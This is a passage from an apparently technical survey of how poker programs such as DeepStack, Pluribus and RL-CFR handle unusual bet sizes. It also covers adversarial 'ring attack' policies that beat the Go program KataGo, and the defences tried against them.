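A chess program can stop searching at a position and replace the rest of the game with one number. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows why this fails when players hide information. It uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. The equilibrium is to choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every choice is worth zero. A program that looked one move ahead using these values could not work out the correct frequencies, because all three choices would have the same value.

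The value of a choice depends on how often the player makes it, so DeepStack's network takes both players' ranges as inputs, along with the pot and the public cards. It returns a value for every hand each player could hold. CFR changes the ranges on every pass, so DeepStack has to run the network again each time.

### Training on random positions

DeepStack's developers trained the networks on random positions. To set the size of each pot, they picked one of several intervals, such as 400 to 2,000 chips or 6,000 to 19,950, and then a whole number within it. They chose the intervals so that the pot sizes would resemble those in games played by older programs.

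To create a range, they sorted the hands by strength and split them into a weaker and a stronger half. They divided the total probability between the halves at random, then repeated this within each half until every hand had a probability. For example, the weaker half might get 30%, and the weakest quarter 5% of the total. The ranges don't have to be realistic, because CFR passes through many unreasonable strategies before it reaches a good one.

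The turn network learned from 10 million of these positions, which took more than 175 years of processor time to solve. The flop network learned from 1 million flop positions, which were solved using the turn network to estimate the value of later play.

This training covers the unusual pot sizes that odd bets create well. The network treats the pot as a continuous quantity, so it has about as many training examples near 7,313 chips as near 7,000. Unusual ranges are harder to cover because there are so many possible combinations of probabilities. The network also takes each range as probabilities over 1,000 buckets of hands, which loses some of the differences between hands.

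The average error on new random positions was 2.6% of the pot for the turn network and 3.4% for the flop network. Both figures use the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squaring them would. The flop network's error was only 0.8% on the positions it had trained on, which suggests that a million examples were too few. Some of the measured error may be harmless, because a position can have several equilibria with different values for individual hands.

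*DeepStack* includes a proof that links these errors to exploitability. If the network's error is always below ε and the program runs T passes of CFR at each decision, exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But the proof assumes that the search includes every legal action, so it doesn't apply to the short lists of bets that DeepStack actually uses.

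### The match with 33 professionals

The developers recruited 33 players from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. The top three would receive 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Eleven players finished, and the group played 44,852 hands in total. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/h.

To reduce the effect of luck, the developers used a method called AIVAT. Suppose a river card raises DeepStack's expected winnings from 200 chips to 500. AIVAT subtracts the 300 chips of luck from the result. It makes similar corrections for DeepStack's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. The corrections average zero even if the estimates of expected winnings are inaccurate, so they don't favour either side.

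This reduced the standard deviation by 85%, as much as playing about 44 times as many hands would have. The adjusted result was 486 ± 40 mbb/h. The best finisher, Martin Sturc, had won 515 mbb/h from DeepStack, but his AIVAT estimate was a long-run loss of 70 ± 119 mbb/h. DeepStack beat each of the other ten finishers by a statistically significant margin.

DeepStack's overall win rate was more than three times that of Libratus, but it faced different opponents. The 22 players who stopped early lost about 742 mbb/h on average, almost as much as if they had folded every hand. The 11 who finished lost 394 on average, and the best six lost between 70 and 212. The players described themselves as professionals, but the developers did not select them for skill at the two-player game.

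The match was also a weaker test of unusual bets. An opponent can find a hard translation threshold in about 100 hands, so 3,000 hands would have been enough to exploit one. Finding errors in a value network would probably take longer, and DeepStack's opponents did not have 20 days to search for weaknesses as a team.

### DeepStack against local best response

Local best response (LBR) was a more direct test. The table shows LBR's winnings, in mbb/h, against DeepStack and two programs that translate bets. Full Cards, which did not group hands, played with stacks of 100 big blinds.

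| LBR's options | Slumbot | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | 522 | −424 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot or all-in on the turn and river | 4,020 | −536 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bets on the turn and river | 3,763 | 2,403 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bets on the flop only | 1,227 | 1,008 | −602 ± 214 |

Full Cards and DeepStack had similar results against LBR when it could bet only the pot or all-in. When LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes on the turn and river, it won heavily from Full Cards but still lost to DeepStack. This is good evidence that re-solving removed the large weakness caused by translation, although the two programs also differed in other ways. The developers included the flop test because DeepStack relies most on its networks in that round, and LBR found no weakness there either.

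DeepStack did not need many bet sizes of its own to beat LBR. LBR lost 479 ± 216 mbb/h when DeepStack's next bet could only be the pot or all-in, and 406 ± 218 mbb/h when it could also be 0.5, 1.5 or 2 times the pot. But as the tests of Full Cards showed, a loss by LBR doesn't rule out smaller flaws.

### ReBeL: training on positions from self-play

Brown and colleagues compare DeepStack's training to learning to judge Go positions from boards with randomly placed stones, because most of the examples would never come up in a real game. Their program, ReBeL, creates its training positions by playing against itself.

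ReBeL starts at the beginning of a hand and searches a few actions ahead, using its current network to estimate the values beyond that. It stores the values it computes as a training example, moves to one of the positions where the search stopped, and searches again from there. As the network improves, the values in later training examples improve too.

To make this work, the researchers had to treat poker as a game with no hidden information. They imagine that only a referee sees the players' cards. At each turn, a player announces how often they would fold, call or raise with every possible hand, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the actual hand. Everyone can then calculate both ranges, so no one has private information, but the game is strategically the same as before. The public information together with the two ranges is called a *public belief state*.

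ReBeL provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. It also beat a top professional by a statistically significant margin.

Self-play mainly reaches positions that the program's own bets produce, so it provides little training on unusual bets. ReBeL's designers therefore varied the bet sizes and stacks at random during training. When Li and colleagues built their own version of ReBeL for RL-CFR, they gave the players between 50 and 250 big blinds, multiplied the pots by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1, and chose the next position at random a quarter of the time. Players could always go all-in. Otherwise, they could bet 0.5, 1 or 2 times the pot at the first two decisions in each search, and only 0.8 times the pot after that.

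This fills the gaps around familiar pot sizes, but probably not every gap in the ranges. When a player calls a bet of four times the pot, the pot becomes nine times as large. Self-play can reach the same pot size through two called pot-sized bets, but the players' ranges may then be quite different from those after one huge bet. DeepStack's random training data includes more unusual ranges but fewer examples of common ones.

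### Student of Games: one random bet size per hand

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes a single method that learns chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. It combines self-play with a search that starts small and adds positions, concentrating on the ones that seem most relevant. The program also trains on some of the positions its network evaluated during these searches, including ones that never came up in its games.

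In poker, the program uses only one size for its bets and raises in each hand, chosen at random between 0.5 and 1 times the pot when the hand starts. It does this in both training and real matches. Over many hands, this exposes the network to the full range of sizes while keeping each search small. Bets of three or ten times the pot are outside this range.

If the previous search didn't include an opponent's bet, the program goes back to the nearest earlier position that the search did include. It adds a branch for the actual bet and searches from there. Like DeepStack, it replies to the real bet without translating it.

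Student of Games beat the 2019 version of Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/h over 3.1 million hands. The main text calls the margin a 95% confidence interval, but the results table calls it one standard error. The win is statistically significant either way. LBR lost 434 ± 9 mbb/h to Student of Games, but LBR could only fold or call in that test, so the result doesn't show how well the program handles unusual bets. Schmid and colleagues rely on DeepStack's earlier results as evidence of that, and argue that a short list of bets doesn't create an easily exploited weakness if the program has access to the opponent's full actions.

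### RL-CFR: learning which bets to consider

In the programs described so far, the designers decided which bets to consider. RL-CFR, the 2024 program by Li and colleagues, trains a second network to choose them for each position. Fold, call and all-in are always included, and the network can add up to three other sizes. For each of these it produces two numbers, x and y, between −1 and 1. If y is negative, the program leaves that bet out. Otherwise the size is

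2.5(x + 1) times the pot,

so x = −0.6 gives a pot-sized bet, and the largest possible size is five times the pot.

To train this network, the researchers solve each position twice, once with the bets the network chooses and once with a default list of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the pot. The reward is the difference between the two solutions in the acting player's expected winnings. The network takes the public cards and the betting as input, but not the ranges, because the ranges change on every pass of CFR, and changing the list of bets along with them could keep CFR from converging.

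RL-CFR beat its researchers' own version of ReBeL by 64 ± 11 mbb/h over 600,000 hands. Both programs used the same value network, so the gain came from the choice of bets. Against Slumbot, RL-CFR won 84 ± 17 mbb/h over 250,000 hands, while the researchers' ReBeL won 18 ± 16. The original ReBeL had won 45 ± 5, and the researchers attribute their version's lower result to having less training data.

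RL-CFR won 23 mbb/h against a version with a longer fixed list of six bet sizes, from 0.25 to 2 times the pot, while using about two-thirds of the computing time. In a test on more than 10,000 river positions, RL-CFR's exploitability was 17 mbb/h, compared with 20 for the group's ReBeL.

The network sometimes adds very small bets, which Tartanian's designers left out. In one example, with a pot of 8 big blinds on the turn, the only bet it adds is the minimum of 1 big blind. RL-CFR then makes this bet 79% of the time, for an estimated gain of 42 mbb/h over the default list.

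In another example, adding a minimum raise gains an estimated 142 mbb/h, although RL-CFR makes that raise less than 2% of the time. The gain is only about 0.4% of the pot, so it may just be error in the network's estimates. The match results are better evidence that the learned lists help.

These results mostly concern the bets RL-CFR makes. In the match against ReBeL, each program had access to the other's strategy, so neither had to handle an unexpected bet. Against Slumbot, RL-CFR used nested subgame solving to reply to off-tree bets.

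### Results across programs

The table lists the published results, in mbb/h won by each program. Supremus is an improved version of DeepStack, and ARMAC is a neural network that plays without search. A dash means neither Schmid and colleagues nor Li and colleagues list a result.

| Program | Against Slumbot | Against LBR with only fold and call |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | – | 428 ± 87 |
| Supremus | 176 ± 44 | 951 ± 96 |
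| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 | – |
| Student of Games | 7 ± 3 | 434 ± 9 |
| RL-CFR | 84 ± 17 | – |
| ARMAC | – | −460 ± 260 |

The margins are of different kinds, and several groups tested their programs separately, so small differences mean little. Neither column measures how well a program responds to unusual bets, because Slumbot doesn't choose its sizes to exploit a particular opponent and LBR never bets in these tests. DeepStack's tests against 56 bet sizes are still the most relevant evidence on that question.

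### What search still leaves open

Search gives a program the correct pot and the correct price of a call, but the program can still misjudge later betting. DeepStack's networks learned from games in which players could bet only the pot or all-in. When DeepStack decides whether to call an unusual bet on the flop, it therefore values the turn and river as if no one will make another unusual bet. It corrects this only when such a bet arrives, after it has already called the first one.

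The short lists also affect the opponent's stored values, just as a poor choice of trained bets does in nested subgame solving. In the earlier flop example, if a bet of 37 is really worth 45 chips to the opponent's hand, no reply can limit that hand to 40 without giving too much to other hands.

Schmid and colleagues call the fixed treatment of bet sizes a limitation and suggest a general method for choosing actions. RL-CFR is one step in that direction. The 2026 poker network by Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm goes further by having no list of bets. But it plays without search, so if it has learned a poor reply to an unusual bet, it can't compute a better one during the hand.

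## Pluribus: six players and partial rounding, 2019

DeepStack can stop its search partway through a hand because its network estimates values from both players' ranges. In 2018, Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos proposed a way to stop early that takes less computation. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, uses a version of their method. Pluribus computes a reply to most unusual bets but still rounds some raises before the flop.

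### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* describes a search that stops at a fixed point, such as the end of a betting round. The opponent then picks one of several *continuation strategies*, each a full plan for the rest of the hand. The program estimates what each plan would earn. Because the opponent can choose any of them, the program needs a strategy that does well against them all.

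The variant of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes shows why one plan is not enough. The program chooses rock, paper and scissors with frequencies r, p and s, and the opponent then replies without seeing the choice. On average, the program earns

- p − 2s against rock
- 2s − r against paper
- 2r − 2p against scissors.

If the search assumes that the opponent will play the equilibrium (40% rock, 40% paper, 20% scissors), every strategy earns zero on average, so the program might always play rock.

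Now suppose the opponent can also choose among three altered versions of the equilibrium, each with a different option's weight multiplied by ten. The paper-heavy version plays paper 87% of the time, so always playing rock against it loses 0.78 points on average. To avoid losing to any of the three, the program needs p ≥ 2s, 2s ≥ r and r ≥ p. Only r = p = 2s satisfies all three conditions, which gives the equilibrium of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

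The result depends on which plans the opponent can choose from. If the opponent could choose only the equilibrium or the rock-heavy version, always playing paper would look safe, even though scissors always beats it. Brown, Sandholm and Amos prove that the method finds an equilibrium if it includes enough plans and the other values it uses are exact. In poker, they got good results with ten or fewer. The opponent chooses separately at each point where the search stops, so ten plans at 100 such points allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. But the opponent must make the same choice in positions they can't tell apart; otherwise they would be playing as if they could see the program's cards.

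### An off-tree bet at the depth limit

The researchers tested the method in flop hold'em. The program had trained on bets of half the pot and the full pot, and the opponent opened with 75% of the pot. The program searched to the end of the first betting round. It estimated the values there by averaging the values for the same betting after a half-pot opening and after a full-pot opening. On the flop, it solved the rest of the game with safe subgame solving.

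With one continuation strategy, this search was more exploitable than the pseudo-harmonic mapping. A search that starts from the correct bet can therefore do worse than rounding if it assumes that the opponent won't adapt. With more strategies, the search became much less exploitable than the mapping, and with 16 it did almost as well as if the program had trained on the 75% bet. Solving to the end of the game would have been slightly better, but the subgame would have been about 10,000 times as large.

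The test covered one opening bet, midway between two trained sizes. Averaging the values of the neighbouring bets should work well there, but might work much worse when the trained sizes are far apart.

### Modicum

The same researchers built a two-player program called Modicum, which ran on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory. Its blueprint took 700 core hours to compute, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8. Modicum searched at every decision and used the blueprint only to estimate values.

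When an opponent raised by a new amount before the flop, Modicum added that raise to the first round, solved the round again in 30 seconds and saved the result. Libratus needed a night on a supercomputer to add three sizes, although it solved those branches in more depth. On the flop, Modicum searched to the end of the round, and from the turn on it solved the rest of the hand.

The table shows its results in mbb/h, with 95% margins.

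| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation strategy | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

The blueprint lost on its own but won narrowly with search. Adding more continuation strategies accounted for 16 of the 63 mbb/h gained against Baby Tartanian8, but the gain from adding them against Slumbot was within the margin of error. A version that estimated flop values with a small neural network lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10 mbb/h.

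Both opponents translated off-tree bets, but Modicum's designers deliberately avoided bet sizes that those programs had probably not trained on, so Modicum's wins don't come from exploiting translation. The wins also don't test the designers' claim that off-tree bets could not hurt Modicum on the first two rounds, because neither opponent used off-tree bets for that purpose.

### When Pluribus rounds a raise

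Extra players make subgames exponentially larger, so solving to the end of the hand is impractical early in the hand. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate that stopping the search sooner cut the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. They call this the most important improvement behind Pluribus.

Each player started every hand with 10,000 chips, or 100 big blinds. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144. The blueprint allowed between one and 14 raise sizes, depending on the decision. The designers chose sizes that earlier versions of Pluribus had used often. It had the most sizes before the flop, the only round in which Pluribus played directly from its blueprint. On the turn and river, it had at most three sizes for the first raise and two for later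 ones.

In the main paper, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm write that Pluribus rounded first-round bets that were slightly different from the sizes it had trained on, and searched if the difference was large enough. The supplement gives a stricter rule, under which Pluribus searched only if the raise was more than 100 chips from every trained size and no more than four players were still in the hand. Otherwise it rounded the raise using the randomised pseudo-harmonic mapping.

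| Situation | Reply to an off-tree bet |
|---|---|
| Before the flop, within 100 chips of a trained size | Mapping |
| Before the flop, further away, five or six players left | Mapping |
| Before the flop, further away, two to four players left | Search to the end of the round |
| Flop, three or more players at the start of the round | Search to the turn or just after the second raise, whichever comes first |
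| Flop with two players, turn or river | Search to the end of the hand |

The limit of 100 chips is one big blind, which matters more in a small pot than in a large one. Suppose Pluribus has trained on raises to 200 and 400, and an opponent raises to 300. Everyone else folds to Pluribus, which has already put in the big blind. It must pay 200 to win 450, so a call requires winning at least 31% of the time. Treating the raise as 200 changes this figure to 22%, and treating it as 400 changes it to 35%. But if Pluribus has raised to 1,000 and the opponent reraises to 3,000, an error of 100 chips changes the required win rate by less than one percentage point.

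The limit on the number of players leaves a larger gap. If the first player to act makes an unusual raise and Pluribus acts next, all six players are still in the hand, so Pluribus rounds the raise however far it is from a trained size. If the other four players fold before Pluribus acts, Pluribus searches instead. Brown and Sandholm don't explain this limit, but a search with five or six players would be much larger.

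Rounding before the flop did less lasting damage to Pluribus than to Claudico, because Pluribus always searched from the flop onwards, starting from the position actually reached. But if it had not yet searched in that hand, it used the blueprint to estimate the players' ranges, so a rounded raise could still make those estimates wrong.

### Adding a bet and searching again

Pluribus's searches typically included no more than five raise sizes. If an opponent chose another size, Pluribus added it to the options at that point and solved the subgame again from its root, usually the start of the current betting round. This resembles the more computationally intensive form of two-player nested solving, except that the two-player method starts just before the off-tree bet.

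Starting from the beginning of the round allows for the possibility that opponents had already changed their strategies before making the unusual bet. This matters because Pluribus used unsafe search, which assumed that opponents had followed the strategies Pluribus calculated for them up to the root. Brown and Sandholm chose unsafe search because careful versions of it tended to win more in matches between programs. It was also about four times as fast, since it could ignore the many hands that players would already have folded. They expected searching from the beginning of the round rather than the latest decision to limit the risk, because two-player tests had found low exploitability when an unsafe search began just after new public cards.

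Solving the round again creates a problem if the new solution conflicts with what Pluribus has already done. Suppose two actions, A and B, are equally good with its hand. The first search chooses A every time, so Pluribus plays A. An opponent then makes an off-tree bet, and the second search chooses B every time. In that solution, Pluribus never reaches the current position with this hand, so the solver could give it a terrible strategy there.

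Pluribus therefore kept the probabilities it had used for its own earlier decisions in the round, but only for the hand it held. The new search could change how it would have played its other hands, and how its opponents would have played all of theirs. Fixing the opponents' earlier actions too would have made Pluribus less able to cope with a player who had switched strategies. When the round ended, the root moved forward and the earlier decisions became fixed.

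### Rounding at the edge of the search

Translation was also still used in estimating later winnings when a search stopped before the end of the hand. Pluribus made these estimates using four continuation strategies: the blueprint and three variants, each with the probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) multiplied by five. All the players, including Pluribus itself, could choose among them. In Modicum only the opponent could choose, which had made the searching program too cautious.

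After an off-tree bet, the position where the search stopped might not exist in the blueprint. Pluribus then used the nearest position that did, which it chose with a deterministic version of the pseudo-harmonic mapping. This is hard translation, so it has a fixed threshold that an opponent could in principle find. If the trained bets were half the pot and the full pot, for example, the threshold would presumably be the mapping's even-odds point, about 71% of the pot.

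The consequences were milder than for the 2009 programs. Pluribus still calculated the price of the current call from the actual bet, and the rounding affected only its estimate of later play. No rounding occurred when the search ran to the end of the hand, as it always did on the turn and river. But the 2018 test with a single continuation strategy shows that poor estimates at the point where the search stops can cancel out the advantage of searching.

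### Why the two-player guarantees fail

With two players, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, provided the players take turns in each seat. If each player computes an equilibrium separately, the resulting strategies still form an equilibrium together.

Neither property holds with more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. If the ring is a clock face, one equilibrium puts the first, second and third players at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock respectively. Another puts them at 9, 1 and 5, and a third at 6, 10 and 2. If the first player follows the first of these equilibria, the second player the second and the third player the third, they end up side by side at 12, 1 and 2 o'clock, which is not an equilibrium.

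Safe subgame solving depends on the same two-player logic. It limits what an opponent can gain from an off-tree bet, and in a two-player game that also limits what the program can lose. With six players, a bet could gain the bettor nothing and still move chips from the program to another player.

With six players, CFR is also no longer guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. It still eliminates certain clearly inferior actions, and its average result in training approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight, but this is little indication of how it will do against new opponents. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that would consistently beat strong humans rather than one that met a theoretical standard. They report no best-response test of Pluribus, so nearly all the evidence of its strength comes from its matches.

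### The two match formats

In one format, five professionals played at a table with one copy of Pluribus. Thirteen professionals took part over 12 days and 10,000 hands. Four of them, Kim, Les, Chou and McAulay, had also played against Libratus. In the other format, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus, which could not cooperate with one another. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Facebook (2019), whose AI researchers helped build Pluribus, later added a result for Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the best six-player specialist.

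The table shows Pluribus's advantage after applying AIVAT, the method also used to reduce the effect of luck on DeepStack's results. The margins here are standard errors, which are about half as wide as 95% margins.

| Format | Hands | Result for Pluribus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 ± 25 |
| Elias against five copies | 5,000 | 40 ± 22 |
| Ferguson against five copies | 5,000 | 25 ± 20 |
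| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32 ± 15 |
| Loeliger against five copies | 5,000 | 5 ± 10 |

Loeliger's result is compatible with a tie, and he is presumably the player that *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on poker and language models, describes as finishing roughly even. The three players lost an average of 23 mbb/h. If their results are independent, the standard error is about 10 mbb/h, so Pluribus's combined win is still statistically significant.

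The result against five humans is less certain than Brown and Sandholm's description of Pluribus as superhuman suggests. Their p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb/h. The evidence for the humans' win over Claudico, which the press release called a statistical tie, was about as strong.

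The players also played 13 hands beyond the planned 10,000, and Brown and Sandholm left these 13 out of the results. Including them would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/h, because Pluribus gained about 33 big blinds in those hands, even after the adjustment for luck.

Together, the results from the two formats are good evidence that Pluribus was better than most of these professionals. They don't show how much search added to its winnings or how much rounding reduced them. The researchers considered it too expensive to test each part of the program separately.

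### How hard the professionals could look

Facebook said the matches gave the players "ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt". The main paper suggests that Pluribus's steady results over the 10,000 hands meant the players had found nothing to exploit.

The results are too noisy to support this. Each half of the match had a standard error of about 35 mbb/h, so the standard error of the difference between the halves was about 50 mbb/h, as large as Pluribus's overall win rate. The players could have found a weakness worth 50 mbb/h halfway through without clearly changing the score.

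The conditions also made it much harder for the players to search together for weaknesses than in 2015 or 2017. Libratus's four opponents played 120,000 hands in total and compared notes every night. Pluribus's 13 opponents played 10,000 hands in total, used aliases and agreed not to discuss the experiment during it. They could see which player was Pluribus, but most played four tables at once, at a combined rate of about 180 hands an hour.

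The professionals' pay gave them little reason to test Pluribus with strange raises. Each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand from a fixed fund of $50,000, depending on their adjusted win rate. Chips won from another human counted as much as chips won from Pluribus, and hands spent experimenting could lower a player's pay.

Pluribus also called or re-raised few of the raises it faced. *Rational AI* (Haaf, Singh and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of the published hands, reports that Pluribus chose to play in about 26% of its first-round decisions, or roughly 2,600 times in the match. The Alberta learner needed about 100 replies to find a hard threshold, but it chose every bet for that purpose. Randomised rounding over small gaps would be harder to detect and less profitable to exploit.

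The games against five copies were a better test in this respect, because every reply to the human's raises came from Pluribus. But only three people played them, and the paper suggests that Ferguson may have lost less partly by folding in difficult situations he didn't recognise. Those folds would have revealed little about how Pluribus handled unusual bets.

The matches are therefore evidence that a program can round small differences in bet size before the flop and still beat strong professionals, at least over a few thousand hands each. The riskier case, a very unusual raise with five or six players still in, may hardly have come up.

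The published hands can't easily settle the question. Haaf and colleagues examined only whether players folded or continued before the flop, not how they responded to different bet sizes. They found that Pluribus played differently after winning or losing a hand, but its strategy was fixed and the stacks were reset each time, so the difference probably comes from their statistical model or from the cards and seats. A study of rounding would need the list of raise sizes in the blueprint, which Brown and Sandholm didn't publish. They also withheld the program's code because people play poker for money. Without either, outside researchers can't tell which raises Pluribus rounded.

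## Go: an agent that searches and still fails in unfamiliar positions

In poker, computing a reply to the actual bet removed most of the losses that translation had caused. Go programs have always searched from the actual position, and their designers don't remove legal moves before training. Yet since 2022, researchers have trained opponents that win most games against KataGo, the strongest public Go program, even though human amateurs can beat these opponents.

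Go has no hidden information. Two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and connected stones of one colour form a group. When a group has no empty points next to it, the opponent captures it and removes it from the board.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. For a given position, its neural network suggests likely moves and estimates the chance of winning. During a game, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations. Each *visit* adds a position to the tree, and the search averages the network's estimate for that position into the estimates for the positions that led to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo was already superhuman with 128 visits per move.

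### Training an opponent against one program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Like local best response (LBR) in poker, it needed access to the strategy it was attacking, but it learned how to attack from its training games, whereas LBR follows a fixed rule.

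The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed in positions that were lost under the scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. After KataGo's last move in these games, its network estimated a chance of winning above 99.5%, but KataGo won about 1% of them. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost every game.

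The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, which produced a different attack. The new adversary builds a small group, gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo without the passing rule.

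| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start.

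Skilled play without the ring attack is much less effective against KataGo. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one after receiving two handicap stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes careful territorial play in the deciding game, not a ring attack. Shin had studied KataGo for months and still doubted that he could beat it consistently with that handicap.

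### Why a longer search only partly helped

KataGo might lose less often with more search only because it builds fewer rings. To test whether search also improved its judgement, Wang and colleagues took ten games KataGo had lost and found the last position in each that it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

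However, the adversary also learned to set up its captures further in advance. Against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 against shorter searches. The researchers then had KataGo search five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, this time using 1 billion visits per position. It still chose a losing move every time.

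The search relies on the network to evaluate positions before the capture. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe in all of them, averaging its estimates gives the same wrong answer. Only lines that reach the capture, or come close enough for the network to detect it, can correct the mistake. With 20 plausible moves per turn, there are about 26 billion sequences of eight moves, so the search can examine only some of them, and it uses the same network to select which ones.

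### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Wu wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, that KataGo had improved mostly in positions close to the capture. He said it would take several more generations of the network for this learning to spread back to the earlier positions where it makes the mistake.

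In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which continued into 2024. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they trained a new program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suspected that KataGo's convolutional network caused the problem, because it passes information across the board step by step.

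The table shows how often ring attacks won after the researchers had trained an adversary against each defended program.

| Program | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | – | 78% |

After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in nearly every game, but it still often lost to the last one. The defence also made it weaker at ordinary Go, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games. The rings in the new attacks differed in size, location, and the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one to another.

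Some of the attacks worked well only against short searches. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another, which does not use a ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones that a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and fewer as KataGo searched more.

The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that always plays an equally strong opponent with the same habits may never explore certain strategies.

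### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network, which cut an adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement, but the earlier defences also looked strong until someone trained a new adversary against them.

KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against ring attacks.

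Other work supports the idea that self-play leaves gaps. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives a chess example in which a network rated a badly losing position as about even. Ordinary search did not visit the position during self-play, so training could not correct the error. The paper proposes a search that looks for such positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) widens training in another way, by starting some self-play games from selected positions instead of an empty board.

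These errors can occur without an adversary. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested self-play programs on Connect Four and Chomp, small games for which the correct moves are known. The programs played well but did not consistently match the exact solutions.

### Missing bets and misjudged positions

Designers of poker programs deliberately leave out some bet sizes, so a program can detect an off-tree bet by checking it against the list of trained sizes. It can also measure the bet's distance from the nearest trained size, as Pluribus does before deciding whether to search. KataGo has no comparable list of familiar positions. Its network produces an estimate for any legal position, and even a confident estimate can be completely wrong.

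Gaps are also harder to fill in Go than in poker. Bet sizes lie on a single scale, so when Libratus added a popular size overnight, it could use the new strategy for nearby sizes too. KataGo also trained on positions that opponents had discovered, but there is no simple scale for comparing rings of stones. Learning to handle one ring gave little protection against another that looked almost the same to a human.

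KataGo and a poker program that solves subgames both search from the correct position, but they differ most in where the search ends. On the river, the poker program can solve the game through to the showdown, so it doesn't need a network to value unfinished hands. KataGo usually has to stop long before the end of the game and rely on its network to evaluate the position.

Poker programs that search with learned values fall between these two cases. On the flop, DeepStack relies on a network to value later play. If the network gives wrong values for the ranges that follow a very unusual bet, DeepStack's search could repeat the error, as KataGo's does with rings. Unlike KataGo, DeepStack can solve the rest of the hand without a network once it reaches the river.

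Search can therefore fail to correct a blind spot even when it starts from the true position. To correct one, it must reach the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates correctly. It must also examine the opponent's strongest replies, or it may never find the line that exposes the mistake. The flop hold'em search with only one continuation strategy failed for a similar reason.

### How far the comparison holds

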